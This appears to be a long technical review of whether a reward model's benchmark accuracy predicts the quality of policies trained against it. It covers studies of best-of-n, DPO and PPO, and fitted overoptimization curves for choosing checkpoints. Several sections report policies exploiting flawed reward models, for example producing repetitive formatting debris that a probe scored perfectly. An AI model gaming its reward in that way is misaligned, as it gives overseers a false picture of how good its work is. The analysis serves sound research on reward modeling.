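| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model worked best for each policy, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the best result for one Llama policy and the worst for its instruction-tuned counterpart. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in its own score each time, but it was the least accurate and never produced the largest rise in gold reward.

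The effect was weaker for larger policies. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test on three policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, came first every time, though in one case its lead was smaller than the margin of error. The best reward model can change with the policy, but it won't necessarily do so.

### A larger judge with nearly constant scores

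*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar mismatch that was not created on purpose. The study trained policies to answer science questions, each with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A small language model acted as the reward model. It judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the weighted total was the reward.

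Most of the judges were probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. One judge instead wrote out a verdict on each criterion. Xie and colleagues compared the judges' decisions on a fixed set of answers with GPT-4o's, using macro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new questions, on which the untrained policy had scored 0.232.

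The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the rewards within groups of four answers to the same question. Xie and colleagues report it for three of the judges.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Trained policy's score (95% interval) | Spread within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) | |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) | |
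| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) | 0.102 |

The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o on the fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Its rewards during training were almost constant. In all eight groups that Xie and colleagues examined, it scored all four answers above 0.95 out of 1. The 1.7B probe did so in one of eight groups, and it trained the best policy. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator preferred that policy's answer to the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions, and the untrained policy's on 6.

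Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards gave the policy little to learn from. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In its usual form, GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the study used that form, nearly constant rewards could still have produced full-sized updates based on tiny, largely meaningless differences, which is the same problem that rescaling causes.

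Spread alone doesn't explain the ranking either. The 8B judge with written verdicts had the widest spread, yet its policy scored lower than the 1.7B probe's, although their intervals overlap widely. The 8B judge was also much less accurate than the probe. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that a good teacher needs both accuracy and variance, but one training run per judge is weak evidence. The macro-F1 scores are also a somewhat uncertain guide to the judges' accuracy in training, because the 1.7B probe used to train the policy learned from fewer labeled answers than the one tested on the fixed set.

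The constant rewards may have been a result of overoptimization rather than the cause of the poor policy. The theory concerns variance at the start of training, but the eight groups come from step 800, the checkpoint that Xie and colleagues evaluated. By then, the policy trained with the 8B probe may have learned to write answers that the probe overrated. The probe gave its answers an average reward of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.506. One answer was full of repeated formatting debris and scored zero with GPT-4o. Measuring the spread of both probes' rewards on the untrained policy's answers would help to tell the two explanations apart.

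## Experiments that compare accuracy with the trained policy's performance

Testing whether accuracy predicts a policy's performance requires several reward models, a test set for measuring their accuracy, a policy optimized with each reward model, and a way to score the policies. Most studies summarize the result as a correlation across the reward models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely accuracy and policy score follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by policy score. Seven studies from 2024 to 2026 report results ranging from a negative relationship to a correlation of 0.87. Only one had people compare the trained policies' answers. The others used benchmark scores, a gold reward, model judges or similarity to a reference text, so their results are only indirect evidence about win rate.

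### Human votes on the trained policies

In the most direct test, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the same answers. For each prompt, the model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had ranked the answers.

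Chatbot Arena users then compared these policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024, without knowing which was which. The study converted their 12,190 votes to Elo ratings, a rescaled form of win rate.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Policy's Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
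| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| *None (untrained policy)* | | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

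The best policy led the worst by 44 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. Four of the nine policies scored below the untrained one. Their intervals overlap with its interval, so training may not have harmed them, but it had no detectable benefit. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter model, and the policy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron, scored lowest.

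Accuracy on human votes predicted Elo best of the metrics that Frick and colleagues tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77, though the overall accuracies in the table give about 0.71. With only nine reward models, the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, which are the most accurate and were used to train the best policies. The correlation among the other seven is only 0.28. Four of the researchers had worked on Athene, but the voting was blind, which protects the Elo ratings from any bias they had.

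The headline correlation is probably also somewhat too high because Frick and colleagues correlated Elo with dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category, and the highest of many correlations on nine data points tends to overstate the true one. The same caution applies to their finding that the correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. But their explanation, that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, is plausible.

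Reward models' scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Elo ratings of the policies trained on them. This shows that the benchmark could not rank the leading reward models of 2024 by how well policies trained on them would perform. It doesn't show that the benchmark would mislead someone choosing between a good reward model and a bad one, because the experimenters had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range.

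A reward model's ability to rank whole language models also had almost no correlation with the trained policy's Elo. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was no better than the untrained one, even though that reward model's ranking of language models had closely matched the human ranking. Errors that cancel out in such a ranking can still put bad answers into training pairs.

Accuracy on verified answers, where a program had checked which answer was correct, correlated with Elo at about 0.60. Adjusting the Elo ratings for style slightly lowered their correlation with accuracy on human votes but did not change their correlation with accuracy on verified answers. Accuracy on human votes may therefore predict Elo well partly because the people who voted in the test set and those who voted on the trained policies favored the same style.

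### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling makes it practical to test many more reward models, since they can all score the same stored answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113. A Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on example answers, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The researchers counted the answer that each reward model scored highest as the policy's answer, then averaged the benchmark scores. Across the reward models, this average had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, measures a win rate.

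Among the categories of RewardBench 2, factuality had the highest correlation with the overall outcome, and mathematics was especially informative about performance in mathematics and coding. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models as generators, but these got so many answers right that it mattered less which answer a reward model picked. For a developer who starts from a strong policy, accuracy may therefore predict performance less well than the correlation of 0.87 suggests, at least on benchmarks that the policy already handles well.

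Wen and colleagues used a gold reward. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivers:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

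Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing the proxy reward and the gold reward, respectively, with identical settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and a value of 0 means optimizing the proxy did not improve the starting policy's average gold reward.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues also ranked the most accurate proxy's policy among the nine and averaged the reciprocal of its rank, so that first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. The average was 0.63, compared with about 0.31 for a proxy chosen at random.

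The design probably makes accuracy look more predictive of the policy's performance than it is, because reversing labels at random adds noise rather than a consistent bias that a policy could exploit, such as higher rewards for longer answers. The 90 pairings of gold and proxy also come from only ten reward models, so they are far from 90 independent observations.

#### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts the outcome better when the test set has more answers to each prompt. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the outcome, using two answers per prompt in the first row and five in the others. The last two measures are alternatives to accuracy. The $\xi$ correlation measures how far one set of scores determines the other, and calibration error was defined earlier.

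| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| $\xi$ correlation with gold scores | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The gains are small, and labeling five answers takes more work than labeling two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally still better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons that labelers would have to make, extra answers per prompt helped somewhat for best-of-n and made no significant difference for PPO.

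#### Specialized tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether a reward model's accuracy on a specialized task predicts policies' performance on that task. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The preferred answer in each test pair is the counsellor's original reply, and the rejected one is a language model's reply with a subtle fault, such as failing to listen. Four policies each wrote 16 replies to held-out prompts, and the study measured how closely the reply each reward model scored highest resembled the counsellor's. It used BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations of their words.

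PRMB accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with this outcome, and accuracy on the general-purpose RewardBench 2 had 0.63. The reported p-values imply nine reward models, which is too few to establish that PRMB predicts the outcome better. PRMB also had an advantage because the counsellor's reply is the ideal in both its labels and the outcome. BERTScore doesn't measure whether a reply that differs from the counsellor's would have helped the client as much.

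*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user. Both answers in a pair are generally good, but only one meets that user's stated criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 and PPO, and a larger language model judged how well the resulting answers met the criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

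Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong because those for two existing personalized test sets were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues also report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. The many pairs make each accuracy estimate more precise but don't make up for having so few reward models, so the study provides little evidence of how well accuracy predicts performance.

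### Reinforcement learning

Accuracy predicted performance less well when Wen and colleagues optimized the same policy with PPO instead of best-of-n. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and the average reciprocal rank of the policy optimized against the most accurate proxy fell from 0.63 to 0.52. They used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting point.

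Accuracy in a particular subject was also less informative under PPO. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15, lower than for any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that during PPO, training on one type of prompt affects the answers to others.

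#### A plateau among good reward models

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the Tulu policy they had used for best-of-16. They measured each resulting policy by its average score on nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version of Tulu that its developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

Twelve of the reward models matched the policy, meaning that they had a Tulu model as their base and their training data included the type of prompt used in PPO. Nine of these had RewardBench 2 scores between 50% and 69%, and the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of the nine are listed with the same base, data and training settings, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so most of the 1.2-point range could be noise.

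The other three matched reward models were poor, partly because the experimenters had deliberately trained some on reversed preferences. They scored 42%, 22% and 6% on the benchmark, where chance is 25%, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 respectively.

The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from the study's published scores for different subsets of the 17.

| Reward models included | Accuracy and best-of-16 | Accuracy and PPO |
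|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 12 that match the policy | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The nine good ones that match | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Across the matched reward models, accuracy clearly separated bad reward models from good ones. Among the nine good ones, it had no detectable value for predicting performance with PPO, but it had some for best-of-16. The best-of-16 result depends heavily on the least accurate of the nine, and the correlation drops to 0.35 without it. The PPO correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models depends even more on a single one, and drops to 0.21 without the model that scored 6%.

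Malik and colleagues report each reward model's best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, which may have made the plateau flatter. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, the results show only the improvement. A developer who had to stop at a fixed step might see larger differences between reward models.

#### Reward models from another lineage

The remaining five reward models did not match the policy. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but different developers fine-tuned them. The other two started from a Tulu model but were trained on the Skywork preference mix, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

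| Base of the reward model | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9% | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9% | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9% | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0% | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4% | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6% | 49.2 | 58.5 |

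All the reward models in the table had the same learning rate and trained for one epoch, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama Instruct raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points but lowered the PPO score by 3 to 6. The policy trained with the most accurate of the 17 reward models scored barely higher than the policy before PPO. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

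With best-of-16, the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among answers from Tulu, the starting policy, so misjudging those answers did not cause their failure. The cause must be something that matters only in reinforcement learning. The reward models may have misjudged the new answers that the policy learned to write, or their scores may have had too little variance across answers to the same prompt. The study did not measure either of these.

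#### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to give long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by taking checkpoints from different points in reward model training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

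For all three tasks and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the most accurate reward models. They also compared the rewards that the most accurate models gave during training with those from the models that produced the best policies. For T5-small, the rewards from the model that produced the best policy varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality, so greater variance could explain only part of the result.

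The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The study scored its policies with another set of reward models, which were themselves only 70% to 78% accurate and hardly better than the best ones used in training. Any errors these evaluators shared with the most accurate training reward models would have favoured the policies trained on those models, so shared errors can't explain the result. Chance might explain it, because the study looked for the best policy among many combinations of reward model and training length. More checkpoints had intermediate accuracy than top accuracy, so noise alone could often make an intermediate one look best. The published surface plots show no repeated runs or error margins that would rule this out.

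Policy performance could in principle drop at the highest reward model accuracies, and Malik and colleagues found something similar when the reward model and policy came from different lineages. But when the lineages matched, more accurate reward models produced policies that were neither better nor worse.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models explain their verdicts, which gives researchers another way to look for problems that accuracy misses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and practical steps in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model correctly picks the comforting answer but gives the bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

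Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models that had almost the same accuracy. RRM-32B scored 74.7% and Qwen3-14B 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark scores improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. When RRM-32B gave a correct verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasons were unsound 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

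To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation contained the same decisive reason. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. For seven reward models, they correlated accuracy and fidelity each with the trained policy's average score on eight benchmarks. The last two columns of the table leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the study's published scores for the other six.

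| Test pairs | Accuracy, seven models | Fidelity, seven models | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance fairly well, and fidelity is only moderately better. RRM-32B should still count, because a developer choosing a reward model most needs to avoid that kind of collapse, and accuracy didn't predict it.

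Two of the seven reward models were trained with Lai and colleagues' own method, which rewards a generative model only when both its verdict and its reason are right. These two models were therefore trained on something very close to the fidelity score, and they produced the two best policies. That supports the training method but makes the correlation a less independent test of the score. As a counterexample, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy scored slightly higher than the one trained with the original model (59.4 against 59.1).

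The fidelity score doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which output a number without a reason. A generative model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The score may work simply because models that give good reasons tend to be better judges.

### Why the correlations differ

The table puts the main results side by side. Correlations are Pearson's unless marked S for Spearman's.

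| Study | Optimizer | Reward models | How the study scored policies | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Average of seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | Share of possible gold reward gain | 0.75 (S) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 9 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | 0.70 (S) |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | Model judge with the user's criteria | 0.26 (S) |
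| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Elo from human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Average of nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | Share of possible gold reward gain | 0.61 (S) |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | Model judge with the user's criteria | 0.37 (S) |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7 | Average of eight benchmarks | 0.22–0.38 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | PPO | Many checkpoints | Other reward models | Best policy at moderate accuracy |

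#### The range of accuracies

A correlation depends on which reward models a study includes, even if accuracy always has the same effect. Suppose each extra point of accuracy improves the policy by $b$ on average, and everything else that affects the policy adds unrelated variation with standard deviation $e$. If the accuracies of the reward models have standard deviation $s$, the correlation is

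$$r=\frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2s^2+e^2}}$$

If $r$ is 0.87 for a wide range of reward models, it falls to 0.66 for a group with half the spread in accuracy and to 0.40 for a group with a quarter of the spread. This accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. Malik and colleagues included everything from leading models to ones that had learned reversed preferences. Lai and colleagues' reward models all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, and Frick and colleagues' all scored between 57% and 67% on Arena votes.

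The narrow range of accuracy does not fully explain the plateau under PPO. The nine good, matched reward models had about a third of the spread in accuracy of all 12 matched ones. If accuracy had the same effect throughout, the narrower range alone would have lowered the correlation from 0.93 to about 0.6 for best-of-16 and from 0.88 to about 0.5 for PPO. The actual correlations were 0.72 and −0.26. Nine reward models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that accuracy keeps helping best-of-n after it stops helping PPO.

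#### The optimizer

When experiments used the same reward models for both best-of-n sampling and PPO, accuracy usually predicted best-of-n performance better than PPO performance. This is expected because PPO performance also depends on reward variance and on how the reward model scores answers that appear only during training.

Frick and colleagues used DPO in a way that resembles best-of-n. They used each reward model only before training, to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. Their correlation of 0.77 is therefore not good evidence about online reinforcement learning, as they acknowledge. Ma and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation for PPO than for best-of-16, but six reward models are too few for that difference to be meaningful.

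#### The test pairs and the outcome

Test pairs seem to predict a policy's performance better when they resemble its intended use. The clearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared prompt categories under best-of-n and found that accuracy on mathematics was about twice as informative about mathematics performance as accuracy on any other category. In Frick and colleagues' study, the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, which may have helped accuracy on human votes predict better than RewardBench. A close match isn't always necessary, since RewardBench 2 shares no prompts with the downstream benchmarks, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on them.

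The outcome measured can change which reward model looks better. Lai and colleagues compared an untrained Qwen3-8B judge with a version they had trained on correct verdicts, and both were 72.9% accurate on HelpSteer3.

| Judge used as reward model | Average of eight benchmarks | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 58.1 | 46.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 53.1 | 58.3 |

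The trained judge produced a policy with a slightly lower benchmark average. That policy scored 6.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares a policy's answers with a baseline's, but 6.5 points lower on AIME, a mathematics competition with definite answers. A study that measured only win rate would have ranked the two reward models in the opposite order from a study that measured only correct answers. Correlations with benchmark averages therefore can't replace correlations with win rate.

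### Filtering and ranking

These experiments support using accuracy to filter reward models. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, a minimum RewardBench 2 score of 45% would have excluded the three worst matched reward models and kept the nine good ones. Scoring is also much faster than training. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took about eight minutes to score on the benchmark, whereas each PPO run occupied 16 GPUs for two days.

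Evidence is mixed on whether accuracy is useful for ranking reward models once the obviously poor ones are excluded. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate reward model trained the highest-rated policy, but the third most accurate, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, produced no detectable gain. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, choosing the most accurate proxy was clearly better than choosing at random. Among Malik and colleagues' nine good, matched reward models, the most accurate trained a policy that scored 59.8, just below the group's average of 60.1. Accuracy seems to be a reasonable way to rank reward models for best-of-n sampling, but an unreliable way to rank those that remain after this exclusion for reinforcement learning.

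A filter based on accuracy alone also lets through reward models that don't suit the policy, like the Llama-based ones, and reward models that a policy can exploit, like RRM-32B. To avoid a mismatch with the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than downloading the model. A developer would use that model's training data and settings on a base from the same lineage as the policy, and add preference data for the kinds of prompt that the policy will train on. In their experiments, the Tulu version of the best recipe scored five points lower on the benchmark than the best Llama version, but the policy trained with it scored six points higher.

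## Choosing a checkpoint during reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning run produces a series of checkpoints, but a frozen reward model has the same held-out accuracy at all of them, so that accuracy can't help a developer choose between them. The policy's average reward usually keeps rising because training maximizes it, but its win rate may peak and then fall.

### Three curves to plot

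Developers can plot three quantities against training steps: proxy reward, the reward model's accuracy on fresh on-policy pairs, and win rate. Proxy reward is the reward model's average score for the current policy's answers, and it takes almost no extra work to obtain because training already computes it. To measure accuracy, developers sample pairs of answers from each checkpoint and have people or a trusted judge label which answer is better. Win rate also requires judgments, but these compare each checkpoint's answers with those of a reference model.

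An idealized case shows how the curves are related. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy moves along the path $\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}$, where $t$ is $1/\beta$. If $g$ is the gold reward, differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$$

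for each prompt, with $y$ and $y'$ drawn from the current policy. A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward can't fall along this path. The gold reward rises only while the covariance is positive. In the last expression, a pair counts as positive if the reward model ranks it correctly and negative if it doesn't, and pairs with larger differences count more.

Accuracy on fresh pairs is an unweighted version of the same quantity, so it roughly tracks the slope of the gold reward curve, not its height. If accuracy drops from 75% to 65%, further training will probably gain less, but the policy isn't necessarily getting worse. As accuracy approaches 50%, there is little reason to expect more improvement. This is only a rough guide because PPO doesn't follow the path exactly and a few large errors can outweigh many small correct rankings.

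*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a frozen reward model becomes less reliable. Even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers, reward model training finds only the parameters that best fit human preferences on those answers. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, different parameters would better fit the answers the policy gives later in training.

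### Predicted and actual preference in summarization

Stiennon and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with human judgments as optimization increased. They used PPO with a range of KL penalties to optimize policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

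Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Summaries from one heavily optimized policy, with a KL divergence of 250, were long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although they still conveyed the gist of the post.

The policies moved much further when the penalty was weaker. Penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The final policies, trained with a later reward model, had divergences of 18 (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 (6.7 billion). That reward model's training data included more than 8,000 pairs of summaries written by policies optimized against the earlier one.

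This curve shows that overoptimization happens with human judges. Each point comes from a separate run with its own penalty, so the curve does not follow a single run across its checkpoints.

### Fitted curves for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to track the decline in much finer detail. In their main experiment, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of different sizes, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted and rescaled the gold reward so that the starting policy scored zero on average and one unit was one standard deviation.

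They found that simple formulas fit the gold reward $R$ well as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL penalty here.) The $a$ term describes the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and the $b$ term describes how errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

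Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. They chose it from several candidates because it fit and extrapolated best, and it can't hold near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

#### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

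$$a-2bd=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{a^2}{4b^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$a-b\log d-b=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2(a/b-1)},\qquad R^*=b\,d^*$$

(One caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

Gao and colleagues plot the fitted coefficients but don't print their values, so the numbers here are illustrative. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gold reward there is 0.8 standard deviations above its starting value. For reinforcement learning with $a=0.75$ and $b=0.3$, the peak is at $d=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold reward of 1.34.

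The formulas also show how much gain a developer loses by stopping at the wrong checkpoint. The table gives the share of the maximum gain that remains, which is the same for all positive values of $a$ and $b$.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
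| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence hurts performance less than stopping at double, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should lean towards an earlier checkpoint. The curves are also fairly flat near the top, so several neighbouring checkpoints may be almost equally good.

#### What moves the peak

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The position of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. If a larger reward model lowered $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example above, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to 55. A developer who then stopped at 55 with the smaller reward model would lose about 18% of the possible gain. Developers therefore can't safely reuse a stopping point found with one reward model when they train with another.

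Policy size seems to matter less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't change it at any given divergence from the initial policy, so its effect resembled stopping the run early. In that setting, choosing a penalty is much the same as choosing a checkpoint, which makes it easier to apply the curve from Stiennon and colleagues to a single run. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

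These curves average over many prompts, and results for individual prompts can look quite different. One of the test prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer with the highest proxy reward as the number of samples grows.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
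| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

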